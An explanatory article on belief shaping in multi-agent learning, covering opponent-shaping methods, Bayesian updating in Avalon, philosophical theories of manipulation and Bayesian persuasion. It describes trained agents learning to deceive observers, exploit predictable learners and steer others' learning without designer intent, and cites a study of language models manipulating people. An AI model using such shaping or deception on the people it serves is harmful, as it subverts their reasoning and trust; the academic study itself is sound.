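# Belief shaping and manipulation in multi-agent learning

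## How one learning agent changes what another believes

In multi-agent learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs, called agents, learn at the same time in a shared environment. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to what happens to it there, which depends partly on what the others do, so each affects what the others learn. In belief shaping, designers train one agent, the shaper, to choose its behaviour partly for its effect on the beliefs or learning of another agent, the target. The techniques come from reinforcement learning, game theory and the economics of information. They also raise an older question from moral philosophy about when changing someone's beliefs for one's own benefit is manipulation rather than ordinary persuasion.

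### Policies, returns and other learners

In this field, an agent is anything that receives observations of an environment and picks actions in it. It might steer a warehouse robot, place orders in a market or play one hand in a card game. After each action it receives a number, called the reward. The agent's policy assigns a probability to every available action, given the current observation or the history of observations. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, so the agent's behaviour depends on the network's adjustable numbers, which are called parameters or weights and written as $\theta$.

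The agent learns in order to raise its return, the sum of its rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.96$, a reward ten steps away counts for about two thirds as much as a reward now. The agent tries actions and uses the results to estimate the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ would raise its expected return fastest. It then takes a small step in that direction and repeats the process.

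With two learners, the first agent's expected return, $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$, depends on its own parameters and on the second agent's, which also change as that agent learns. A naive learner treats the other agents as a fixed part of its environment.

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example. In each round two players choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these rewards, with the row player's first:

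| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In a single round, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does: 0 instead of −1 if the other cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other defects. Yet both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Any payoffs with the same ranking create the same dilemma. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the ranking is $T > R > P > S$, where $T$ is the temptation to defect alone, $R$ the reward for mutual cooperation, $P$ the punishment for mutual defection, and $S$ the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone.

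When the game is repeated, a player can respond in each round to what the other did in the last. If players remember only the previous round, a policy consists of five probabilities, which are the chances of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates gets −1 a round. A player who always defects gets 0 once and −2 in every later round, which at $\gamma = 0.96$ is a discounted average of −1.92. Against a player who always defects, defecting is better, because it gets −2 a round while cooperating gets −3. One player's policy therefore determines which behaviour the other's learning will reinforce. Naive learners, which each follow their own gradient, make poor use of this influence, and Foerster and colleagues found that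 they learn to defect with high probability when randomly initialised.

### Belief and Bayes' rule

A player who knew it faced tit-for-tat would know how to respond, but it cannot see the other player's policy and has to infer it from behaviour. In this literature, an agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to things it cannot see, such as another agent's policy, goal or role, and the term implies nothing about inner experience.

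The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two norms that most Bayesians accept for such probabilities. They must be non-negative and sum to 1. And when new evidence arrives, a reasoner should drop every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor, so that they again sum to 1. Applied to one agent watching another's actions, this is Bayes' rule:

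$$b'(z) = \frac{\pi(a \mid z)\, b(z)}{\sum_{z'} \pi(a \mid z')\, b(z')}$$

Here $b(z)$ is the observer's probability that the other agent has role $z$, $\pi(a \mid z)$ is the probability that an agent in that role takes action $a$, and $b'(z)$ is the observer's updated probability of role $z$ after seeing $a$.

In a five-player game of Avalon, two hidden spies try to sabotage the other three players. A loyal player knows that two of the other four are spies, so it starts by giving each of them a 0.5 probability of being one. Suppose spies cast a certain kind of vote 60% of the time and loyal players 20% of the time. Out of 100 such players, 50 would be spies, 30 of whom would cast the vote, and 50 would be loyal, 10 of whom would cast it. Seeing a player cast the vote therefore raises the probability that the player is a spy to 30 out of 40, or 0.75. A second vote of the same kind raises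 it to 0.9. If the player had not cast the first vote, the probability would have fallen to one third.

The result depends on the observer's starting belief and its model of how each role behaves, neither of which the rule supplies. An observer who began at 0.1 would have reached only 0.25 after the first vote. To see how the model matters, suppose the spies learn to cast the telltale vote only 20% of the time, as loyal players do. The vote now carries no information, and a well-informed observer should stay at 0.5 whatever it sees. An observer still using the old 60% figure will treat the absence of the vote as a sign of innocence and drop to one third. That conclusion is unwarranted because the observer has calculated correctly from an outdated figure. Much of the later argument about manipulation concerns cases like this one, where it is hard to say whether the fault lies with the observer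 or with the agent that changed its habits.

### Evidence, payoffs and the course of learning

Economists distinguish two direct ways to influence a rational, self-interested agent: providing tangible goods and providing information (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). In a learning system, the tangible goods are rewards. A shaper can change the target's rewards, or it can leave them alone and provide information that changes what the target believes they are. Lin and colleagues modeled the pure information case, in which one agent sends messages and a second agent acts. The messages don't directly affect anyone's reward, so the sender can gain only by changing the receiver's belief. The receiver can ignore the messages, and will learn to do so unless heeding them benefits it too.

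A third way to influence another agent is through its learning updates. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that an agent's actions enter the observation histories from which other agents learn. The shaper can therefore affect the target's policy after training as well as its current behavior. Any one action usually has a tiny effect. If the target averages over a batch of $B$ parallel episodes before each update, a single action changes that update by an amount of order $1/B$, but the shaper acts in all $B$ episodes, so these small effects add up.

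A single move can work in all three ways. When a shaper defects in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it lowers the target's reward in that round. It also gives the target evidence about how the shaper plays, and it adds one more round to the data behind the target's next gradient step. One can still pull the three apart by asking which kind of target each would affect:

- Changed payoffs matter even to a target that already knows everything about the game and the other players.
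- Evidence matters only to a target that is uncertain about something, though its weights may be frozen and its training long over.
- The course of learning matters only for a target whose policy is still changing, and the effect depends on the procedure that changes it.

The distinction also matters ethically. People have long-standing views about bribes, threats and lies, which change payoffs or evidence. They have fewer settled views about arranging someone's experience so that a known learning procedure leads them to a chosen end point, although animal trainers and advertisers have long done something similar.

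### The direct term and the shaping term

One piece of calculus covers shaping through beliefs and shaping through learning. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, describe the target by an internal state $\eta_t$ that determines how it acts. The state changes by an update rule $U$:

$$\eta_{t+1} = U(\eta_t, \theta_1, \xi_t)$$

The symbol $\theta_1$ stands for the shaper's parameters and $\xi_t$ for whatever the target observes at time $t$, including the shaper's action. The shaper wants to raise some objective $J_1$, normally its own expected return, which depends on its own parameters and on the target's state. If the functions involved are smooth enough to differentiate, the gradient of $J_1$ has two parts:

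$$\nabla_{\theta_1} J_1 = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial \theta_1}}_{\text{direct term}} + \underbrace{(\nabla_{\theta_1} \eta_t)^\top \nabla_{\eta_t} J_1}_{\text{shaping term}}$$

The direct term is what the shaper gains by changing its behaviour while the target's state stays the same. The shaping term is how far a change in the shaper's behaviour moves the target's state, multiplied by how much the shaper gains from that movement. The first factor is zero if the target ignores the shaper, and the second is zero if the shaper's return doesn't depend on the target's beliefs or actions. In either case, only the direct term remains.

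The Avalon example fits this form. Let $p$ be the spy's probability of casting the telltale vote, let loyal players cast it 20% of the time, and assume the observer knows $p$. An observer who starts with a belief of 0.5 that a player is the spy, and then sees that player cast the vote, updates to $b = p/(p + 0.2)$. Suppose the vote helps the spy but suspicion hurts it, so that the spy's objective is $J = p - 4b$. At $p = 0.6$, the direct term is $+1$. The belief rises at a rate of 0.3125 per unit of $p$, so the shaping term is $0.3125 \times (-4) = -1.25$. The total is $-0.25$, so the spy learns to cast the vote less often, whereas an agent that followed only the direct term would learn to cast it more often.

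The equations do not specify what the state is. It may be a belief, in which case $U$ is Bayes' rule, as in D-BOS, the method Sane and colleagues developed. It may instead be the target's network weights, in which case $U$ is the target's own gradient step and the general form yields LOLA, the method Foerster and colleagues introduced. These states can differ greatly in size, since a belief about which of two roles a player holds is one number, while a network can have millions of weights.

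A shaper can learn to steer another agent's learning without using the chain rule to differentiate through that agent's updates. Meulemans and colleagues treat a long run of games, during which the target updates its policy many times, as a single episode for the shaper, and train the shaper to maximise its total return over the whole run. The target's learning is then part of the shaper's environment, and the shaper learns about it by trial and error, without access to the target's weights or learning rule. An agent rewarded over a period long enough to include another agent's learning therefore has an incentive to steer that learning, even if its designer didn't intend this or write a shaping term into the code.

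### One gradient, opposite effects

If the observer in the Avalon example is instead a teammate who can help only if it recognises the agent's role, one sign in the objective changes, giving $J = p + 4b$. The direct term is still $+1$, but the shaping term is now $+1.25$, so the agent learns to make the revealing move more often, whereas the agent in the original example learned to hide its role. The formula and the observer's use of Bayes' rule are the same as before.

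Sane and colleagues intend their method to work this way. They give the agent no separate reward for deceiving or cooperating, so the game's rewards determine which way it pushes beliefs. In a game with both allies and enemies, the agent may need to deceive and cooperate at the same time. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) had already paired the two behaviours, on the grounds that collaborators coordinate better when they share their intentions, while a competitor may gain by concealing them.

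Most people would call the second agent helpful and have doubts about the first, though spies in Avalon are supposed to hide their role. The difference is hard to define, but it can't be influence alone, because every agent that acts in view of a learner influences it. Even a naive learner that has never modelled another agent changes the data its neighbours learn from. If influence were enough for manipulation, every agent that others can observe would count as manipulative.

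Counting only influence that an agent has learned to exert for its own benefit doesn't help either, because both agents in the example use their shaping terms to raise their own return. Harm to the target looks like a more promising criterion. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) includes an experiment with iterated matching pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails and one player's gain is always the other's loss. Two naive learners came out about even, but a trained shaper won 0.99 points a round out of a possible 1 against a naive learner, which lost the same amount. Giving an agent a fuller record of past play, without the training, was not enough to produce the effect.

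But in a game like that, any winner harms the loser, even by playing well, so the loss alone doesn't distinguish the shaper from other winners. The way the shaper won is more suspicious. A player who shows heads or tails at random, with equal chances, loses nothing on average whatever the opponent does. The shaper could win nearly every round only because the target's play had become predictable and the shaper had learned to take advantage of that. Philosophers' accounts of manipulation differ on whether taking advantage of a weakness in how someone learns or reasons counts as manipulation, and on whether it matters who caused the weakness.

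## What philosophers count as manipulation

Philosophers mostly discuss manipulation between people, and they argue from cases. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), opens with a case in which Tonya plans to do one thing, Irving wants her to do another, and his reasons haven't persuaded her. He might charm her, exaggerate the benefits of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, warn her that her friends will reject her, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Most people would call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to find anything they share. Exaggeration works best if Tonya doesn't notice it, whereas she will notice nagging, and a threat to sulk may be sincere.

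Noggle separates the question of which influences are manipulation from that of when and why manipulation is wrong. The distinction is also useful when discussing learning agents, because the shaper that won at matching pennies by exploiting a predictable opponent might clearly have manipulated that opponent without wronging anyone.

### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Rational persuasion influences a target by giving it evidence or reasons it can assess. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) adds that such persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the target's scrutiny.

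Coercion also leaves the target's reasoning intact. A person who hands a wallet to an armed robber has reasoned well, because the robber has changed the options so that complying is the best one. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, points out that coercers depend on the victim's reasoning, since a threat fails if it gives the victim no good reason to comply. Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Noggle treats it as one kind of manipulation among several, as do Akbulut and colleagues.

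The philosopher Joel Rudinow describes a case, which Noggle retells in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a malingerer fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer to get a bed in a psychiatric ward. The officer believes him and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist on duty sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him. The malingerer has changed the officer's beliefs and the psychiatrist's options. Some writers call both of these manipulation, while others use the word only for the deception of the officer. The narrower use fits the distinction between changing a learner's evidence and changing its payoffs.

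Defining manipulation as any influence other than persuasion or coercion makes it far too broad. Few people would call dressing up for a job interview manipulative, yet it isn't coercion, and it isn't persuasion either, since one smart outfit is poor evidence of what the wearer is usually like.

### Getting around the target's reason

According to Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, the dominant view among philosophers is that manipulation occurs only if the influencer intentionally bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. The view works well for subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes a viewer want a drink without any deliberation at all. (Real subliminal advertising is probably much weaker.)

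If "bypass" means that the target doesn't deliberate, none of Irving's tactics qualify, because Tonya deliberates in every case. If it means any non-rational influence, the definition is too broad. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs work on a smoker's feelings and may tell the smoker nothing new, but they are not obviously manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the example of testimony, since people routinely accept what a credible speaker tells them without consciously weighing it.

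Defenders have responded by dropping the claim that manipulation bypasses reasoning, while still holding that it damages reasoning. On Jason Hanna's account, manipulation uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators need their targets to keep reasoning, because they exploit the target's capacity to respond to reasons so that she does the wrong thing, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. This version suits learning agents better than the original, since a shaper that works through a target's update rule needs that rule to keep running.

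In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle worries that "reason" has too many meanings in these accounts. The Avalon observer shows the problem, because it still thinks that spies cast the telltale vote 60% of the time after they have stopped doing so. It responds perfectly to the reasons it has but badly to the facts, so whether the spies have undermined its reasoning depends on which of the two is the standard.

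### Hidden influence and the overt guilt trip

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their account explains why framing can look manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when the surgeon describes a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate. A patient who noticed the effect could correct for it, so a surgeon who exploits it relies on the patient not noticing.

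Overt guilt trips are the usual counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. The target typically knows what the other person wants and how they are trying to get it, but may still give in. A teenager nagging for a phone hides nothing either. Klenk mentions house buyers who recognise the smell of fresh cookies as a sales trick, and subscriptions so tedious to cancel that customers give up, knowing exactly why.

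Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that overt cases of this kind are not manipulation. If the target cannot resist the pressure, it is coercion. If she can resist and gives in, she has acted for a bad reason, but the decision was still hers. This reply is consistent, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation. Radim Bělohrad suggests instead that manipulators hide their intentions, even when the influence itself is visible. That fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while he plans to destroy him, but it doesn't fit the teenager.

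Klenk also objects to the hidden-influence account on moral grounds. If manipulation has to be hidden, influence stops being manipulation once it is exposed, and this puts the burden on potential victims to get better at spotting it.

The covertness account is also too broad when applied to learning agents. A naive learner treats other agents as part of its environment, so all their influence on its learning is hidden from it. This includes the influence of other naive learners, which have no model of the learner, so covertness alone can't distinguish them from an agent that is shaping its learning.

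All agents disturb each other's learning, but that doesn't settle whether it is acceptable to train one of them to do it to its own advantage. People have defended nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented, meant to improve what people choose) on the grounds that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager, for example, has to put something at eye level, so it may as well be the salad. Noggle answers this argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with the example of a crowded subway car. Jones, who is travelling to a job interview, can't avoid bumping into people, and he uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some jostling was inevitable doesn't excuse what Jones did.

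### Trickery, with and without falsehood

A simpler idea is that manipulators deceive. In 1980, Robert Goodin proposed two criteria for manipulation, that the influence is deceptive and that it goes against the target's presumed will. A swindler who poses as a police officer and talks someone into withdrawing their savings clearly meets both criteria.

The deception account has difficulty with cases in which the manipulator says only true things. One case in Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) is a charity that collects money for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries. A defender of the account can reply that this is deception by omission, since the donors still end up with a false belief. The account requires a false belief but not a false statement that produces it.

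That reply fails for another of Noggle's cases. Two people are competing for the affection of a third, and one of them is a chemist who tends to bore people at dinner by thinking aloud about work. The rival mentions a new finding in chemistry only to set off a long, annoying monologue. The finding is true and relevant to the chemist's work, and the chemist may be grateful to hear of it. The rival has manipulated the chemist, even though nobody has stated a falsehood or come to believe one.

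Noggle defines manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it if and only if it is relevant to the situation. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Lies, true but irrelevant distractions, temptation and Iago's efforts to make Othello jealous each lead someone away from one of these ideals.

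Noggle discusses a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. On Noggle's reading, the students gave Skinner a desire to move without making him believe he had a reason to. Of Noggle's cases, this one most resembles steering a reinforcement learner, because the students influenced Skinner purely by choosing when to reward him.

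For Noggle, the ideals that matter are the influencer's. He wants manipulation to work like lying, where someone who asserts what they think is false is lying even if it turns out to be true. He also wants people to be able to tell when they are manipulating someone, since there is little point in forbidding something that people can't recognise in their own conduct. The same technique can therefore be manipulation or not, depending on whether the influencer means to move someone away from those ideals or toward them. For example, a therapist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with what the patient thinks best is not manipulating the patient.

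Critics raise the cases of the sincere bigot, who stirs up fears he believes are justified, and the sincere advertiser. Noggle accepts that neither manipulates and says we can blame them for other things. Anne Barnhill and Hanna have explored objective standards instead. The choice is easier for a trained network, because there is usually no good evidence that it has any view about what its target ought to believe. A standard based on the influencer's own view would then give no answer, so one has to judge the target's beliefs by an objective standard.

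### Pressure short of coercion

Klenk gives a case that does not fit the trickery account well. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat what he has made. She may be right to believe him and to be alarmed, yet his threat is emotional blackmail, which is a very clear case of manipulation.

On a third account, manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it because resisting would be awkward. On a scale from persuasion, which exerts no pressure, to coercion, which exerts the most, the doctor is somewhere in the middle. Most writers who defend this idea, however, claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate, and don't offer it as a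 definition that would also cover Iago.

Rudinow combined the two ideas. He counted an influence as manipulation if it works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. Pressure therefore qualifies only when the manipulator aims it at something that makes the target unable to resist. An obvious objection is that this definition doesn't explain why we use one word for both kinds of influence.

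In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle argues that trickery and manipulative pressure both work by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery leads the target to hold a false belief, and manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, which means against their own better judgement. Noggle builds on this idea in the 2025 book *Manipulation*. On this theory, manipulation is influence that operates by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes, often through a known bias or the pull of a smaller but immediate reward.

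As Shlomo Cohen has argued, the claim about akrasia is the weak point. Carola might weigh a bad lunch against her husband's safety and rightly decide to eat it. Noggle could reply that Mark has then coerced her, or simply changed her incentives, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum give the same kind of reply about guilt trips, and its drawbacks are about as serious here.

The account of manipulation as pressure matters less between learning agents. A threat changes the target's payoffs. The target has chosen well if it maximises its expected return, correctly predicts that the shaper will carry out the threat, and gives in. Pressure is then manipulative only when the target gives in to a threat it should have ignored, which it does because it is wrong about the shaper or its own interests.

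### Indifference to reasons

Philosophers have asked what manipulators intend to do to their targets, but Klenk thinks they should have asked what manipulators don't care about. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a manipulator chooses a means of influence because it works, not because it reveals reasons to the target. Klenk first called this negligence, but later called it indifference because a manipulator may plan with great care. The idea is modeled on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

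This account covers both pressure and trickery with a single condition, since Mark and Iago both use whatever will get the result. It also covers people with no plan to mislead anyone, such as a website owner who runs automatic tests of several page designs and keeps the one that sells most, without ever looking at how it sells.

Gorin similarly defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Klenk sees the difference as one between caring about the outcome and caring about the method. A marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine need not care whether each passer-by would be better off taking it. What matters for Klenk is that the marketer chose the poster because it gives readers something to reason with.

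The clearest case separating indifference from trickery is a politician who doesn't care about the environment but discovers that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. The voters have accepted a true conclusion for good reasons, so it is hard to find an ideal of belief they have violated. Klenk still counts them as manipulated, because the politician would have used bad arguments just as willingly.

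I suspect many readers will disagree with Klenk here, and learning agents make the view harder to accept. Reinforcement learning selects behaviour by its return. The teammate in the Avalon example learned to reveal its role because revealing it produced a higher return, and it would have learned to conceal its role if that had produced a higher return. By the test of indifference, it is as much a manipulator as the spy. Klenk recognises a version of this danger, that all generative AI systems might necessarily count as manipulative, which would make the label useless for telling good uses from bad ones.

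As a first step toward applying the idea, Klenk suggests comparing what a system did with what it would have done if it had aimed to reveal reasons to this particular target. For learning agents, researchers can run this comparison by training a second agent to inform the observer as well as possible and checking where the two agents behave differently. The teammate would probably pass and the spy would fail. But the politician would pass too, since honest advocacy would have produced the same speeches. So either the comparison misses some manipulation or she wasn't manipulating. I find the second more plausible, at least if the question is what happened to the voters.

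Not everyone expects philosophers to find a definition of manipulation. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), Cohen reviews the attempts and finds that no good theory can be built from rational persuasion, deception, coercion or any existing combination of them. He proposes instead that manipulation is a cluster of features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and being non-transparent, with no sharp boundary and no feature that every case must have. He and Noggle have since debated this in a special issue of the Journal of Practical Ethics.

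### Description or condemnation

Most philosophers avoid making manipulation wrong by definition, as murder is because the word means wrongful killing. In everyday speech, "manipulation" nearly has that kind of meaning. Allen Wood avoids it because he thinks moral argument should point to facts that justify a condemnation, and a word can't be used to do that if the condemnation is already part of its meaning.

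If "manipulation" is a descriptive term, some manipulation may be fine. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where the bomb is seems justified. Noggle holds in the 2025 book that manipulation is always presumptively immoral, because it gets someone to make a mistake and mistakes are bad, but that extreme situations can justify it. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He counts the small non-rational touches people use to put each other at ease as manipulation, and thinks social life would go badly without them.

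Marcia Baron argues that the presumption against manipulation is sometimes outweighed and sometimes doesn't arise at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle gives misdirection in games and sports as a case where it doesn't arise. A spy in Avalon who throws suspicion on a loyal player, for example, has done nothing that needs an excuse. Researchers test most shaping methods in games, so their results can show that an agent can manipulate without showing that it did anything wrong.

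AI safety researchers often use "manipulation" in the condemning sense. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind use it interchangeably with "harmful manipulation". They consider every manipulative attempt harmful as a process because it subverts the target's reasoning, even if the outcome is harmless. They measured process and outcome separately in nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in total. Some participants discussed the topic with a language model, while a control group read static information cards. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. This is a good practical reason to describe a method separately from judging its effects, even for people who think both are bad.

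### When the target is an artificial learner

Several common explanations of why manipulation is wrong presuppose that the target is a person. They appeal to the target's autonomy, to the consent that manipulation invalidates, or to the Kantian idea that one shouldn't use a rational agent merely as a tool. Probably none of these explanations applies to a network trained to play matching pennies.

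That alone doesn't show that nobody can manipulate such a network. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. If manipulation doesn't require a loss of autonomy, a target with no autonomy to lose might still be manipulated.

Noggle describes ideals for belief, desire and emotion, and those for belief apply to a simple learner almost unchanged. Bayes' rule fixes how far a given piece of evidence should move a given starting belief, so one can show that an observer's belief has moved too far, or in the wrong direction, without assuming that the observer has any experiences. The ideals for desire have a rough counterpart, because a policy can fail to match the agent's own estimates of what would raise its return, but those for emotion have no clear one. Although Noggle wrote the Mistake Account for minds, it needs little more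 than a norm of correct inference.

The norm needs a reference point, though, because one can judge the outdated Avalon observer by its own model or by how spies now behave. Philosophers debate the same question about people in terms of subjective and objective reasons, and they haven't settled it.

On one view, a shaper that exploits an error of inference manipulates its target only in a functional sense. "Manipulate" then describes how the effect came about, as when a pilot manipulates the controls of a plane, and nobody has been wronged. Philosophers have made similar proposals about artificial manipulators. Some say that a program without intentions can manipulate in a looser sense, or exert "manipulation-like" influence, and Klenk allows that one can infer a system's indifference from its function without asking what it intends. It seems natural to treat the target the same way.

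In the functional sense, even a thermostat can be manipulated. A person who holds an ice cube against it makes the heating come on by feeding it a misleading reading, but it would be odd to put this in the same category as Iago's deception of Othello. A defender can reply that manipulation comes in degrees, and that a target which holds beliefs about other agents' roles, and revises them based on what those agents do, can be manipulated in a much fuller sense than a thermostat can. I think that is right, but it means that calling something manipulation is less informative when the target is simple than when it is sophisticated.

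Another view is that manipulation wrongs the people the target acts for. Suppose a small firm buys its supplies through a program, and a seller's agent has learned that the program treats a run of early refusals as a sign of scarcity. The agent refuses a few times, and the firm overpays because of a decision it had delegated to the program. The program itself loses nothing it cares about. Rudinow's malingerer did something similar when he gave the officer a false belief and left the hospital to bear the cost. The view also fits Sophie Gibert's claim that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, since we can ask which of the firm's rights the seller infringed.

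The consent that matters here is that of the people the programs act for. A firm that enters its program in a trading competition has presumably accepted that others will try to exploit it, unlike a firm that is just buying paper. If two networks play matching pennies in a simulation and act for nobody, then on this view there is no victim, however badly one of them loses.

The two views are compatible because one concerns what the word "manipulation" describes and the other concerns who has a complaint. They would conflict only if someone insisted that manipulation must wrong its immediate target, or if some artificial learner turned out to have interests of its own, since it too might then have a complaint.

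### Four questions to put to any case

Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we don't need to agree on a definition, and can instead ask whether the specific feature that makes people suspicious of an influence is a problem. The accounts above rely mostly on four features. Harm isn't one of them, because every winner of a zero-sum game harms the loser, although Micah Carroll and colleagues make it one of four axes for assessing AI systems. Intent isn't either, because it is unclear what would count as a trained network's intention.

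1. Does the influence work through evidence? It does if it would have no effect on a target that already knew the relevant facts. True but selective evidence still counts as evidence, and economists study how far a sender can get with it under the name of Bayesian persuasion. A "yes" is therefore compatible with manipulation, but a "no" rules out rational persuasion.

2. Is the influence hidden? Conscious awareness is no help with a program, so the test has to be whether the target's model of the situation includes what the shaper is doing. One can check by giving the target a correct description of the shaper's policy and seeing whether the effect survives. An overt guilt trip often survives this. The spy's advantage over an observer with outdated figures does not.

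3. Does it leave a false belief? A probability isn't true or false in itself, so the comparison has to be with an observer who has the right model of each role. Once spies vote as loyal players do, that observer's 0.5 is ignorance, while the outdated observer's one third is error. Bad luck has to be set aside here: a loyal player who happens to cast the telltale vote will raise a perfect reasoner's suspicion to 0.75, and nobody has misled anyone.

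4. Does it depend on a flaw in the target's inference? The test is whether an ideal reasoner with the same starting information and the same observations would have been moved in the same way. If the spies changed their habits yesterday and the observer has had no chance to find out, an ideal reasoner might well have made the same error, and it is hard to call it a flaw. If the observer has watched fifty games under the new habits, learned each time who the spies were, and still uses the old figure, the spies are living off a flaw.

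## Steering a rational observer with true evidence

A shaper can get a target to do what the shaper wants more often, even if the target knows exactly how the evidence is produced and correctly updates on it by Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out when this is possible. In its model, a sender chooses a rule for producing evidence before anyone knows what the evidence will show. The receiver sees both the rule and the result, updates her beliefs, and takes the action that is then best for her. The sender can't hide or alter the result, and can't pay or threaten the receiver.

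### The prosecutor's test

Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth is, and a judge who wants the right verdict. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one, and 0 otherwise, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes she then does what the prosecutor prefers.) Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

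With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect test, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with a test that is sometimes wrong. Suppose it always reads "guilty" for guilty defendants, and reads "guilty" for innocent ones with probability $x$. After that reading, the judge's probability of guilt is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7x}$$

This probability is at least 0.5 as long as $0.7x \le 0.3$, or $x \le 3/7$. The prosecutor wants as many "guilty" readings as the judge will act on, so he sets $x = 3/7$. Out of 100 defendants, the test then reads "guilty" for all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, knowing that half are innocent.

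No other test produces more convictions. If the test sometimes cleared a guilty defendant, the prosecutor would lose that conviction and have less room for false positives. And if the judge strictly preferred to convict after a "guilty" reading, the prosecutor could get more convictions by making the test slightly less accurate. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both features are fairly general. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain it is right, and when she takes one the sender likes better, she is usually indifferent between it and another action.

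### Why beliefs average to the prior

The judge ends up with one of two beliefs. With probability 0.4 the test reads "innocent" and her belief falls to 0, and with probability 0.6 it reads "guilty" and her belief rises to 0.5. The average is where she started:

$$0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$$

If an observer uses Bayes' rule with a correct model of the evidence, her possible beliefs after seeing it must average to her prior. If she could expect to be more suspicious tomorrow on average, she should already be more suspicious today. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a spread of beliefs with this property Bayes plausible. They prove that for every such spread, some test produces it, so the sender faces no other restriction.

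The prosecutor can't raise the judge's average suspicion, but he gains because she convicts whenever her belief in guilt is at least 0.5 and acquits otherwise. Lowering her belief from 0.3 to 0 for 40 defendants loses him no convictions, since she would have acquitted them anyway, and it allows her belief about the other 60 to rise to 0.5.

In general, we can find the most the sender can get by plotting his expected payoff against the receiver's belief $\mu$ and drawing the lowest concave curve that lies nowhere below the plot. The height of the curve at the prior is this maximum. For the prosecutor, the plot is 0 below $\mu = 0.5$ and 1 from there on, so the curve is $2\mu$ up to 0.5, and the most he can get at a prior of 0.3 is 0.6. If the sender's payoff is concave in the belief, he does best to reveal nothing, and if it is convex, he does best to reveal everything.

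### Whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge

The prosecutor influences the judge only through evidence. He hides nothing about that evidence, leaves the judge with no false beliefs, and doesn't rely on a flaw in her inference. Yet Kamenica and Gentzkow understandably describe the sender as acting "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit".

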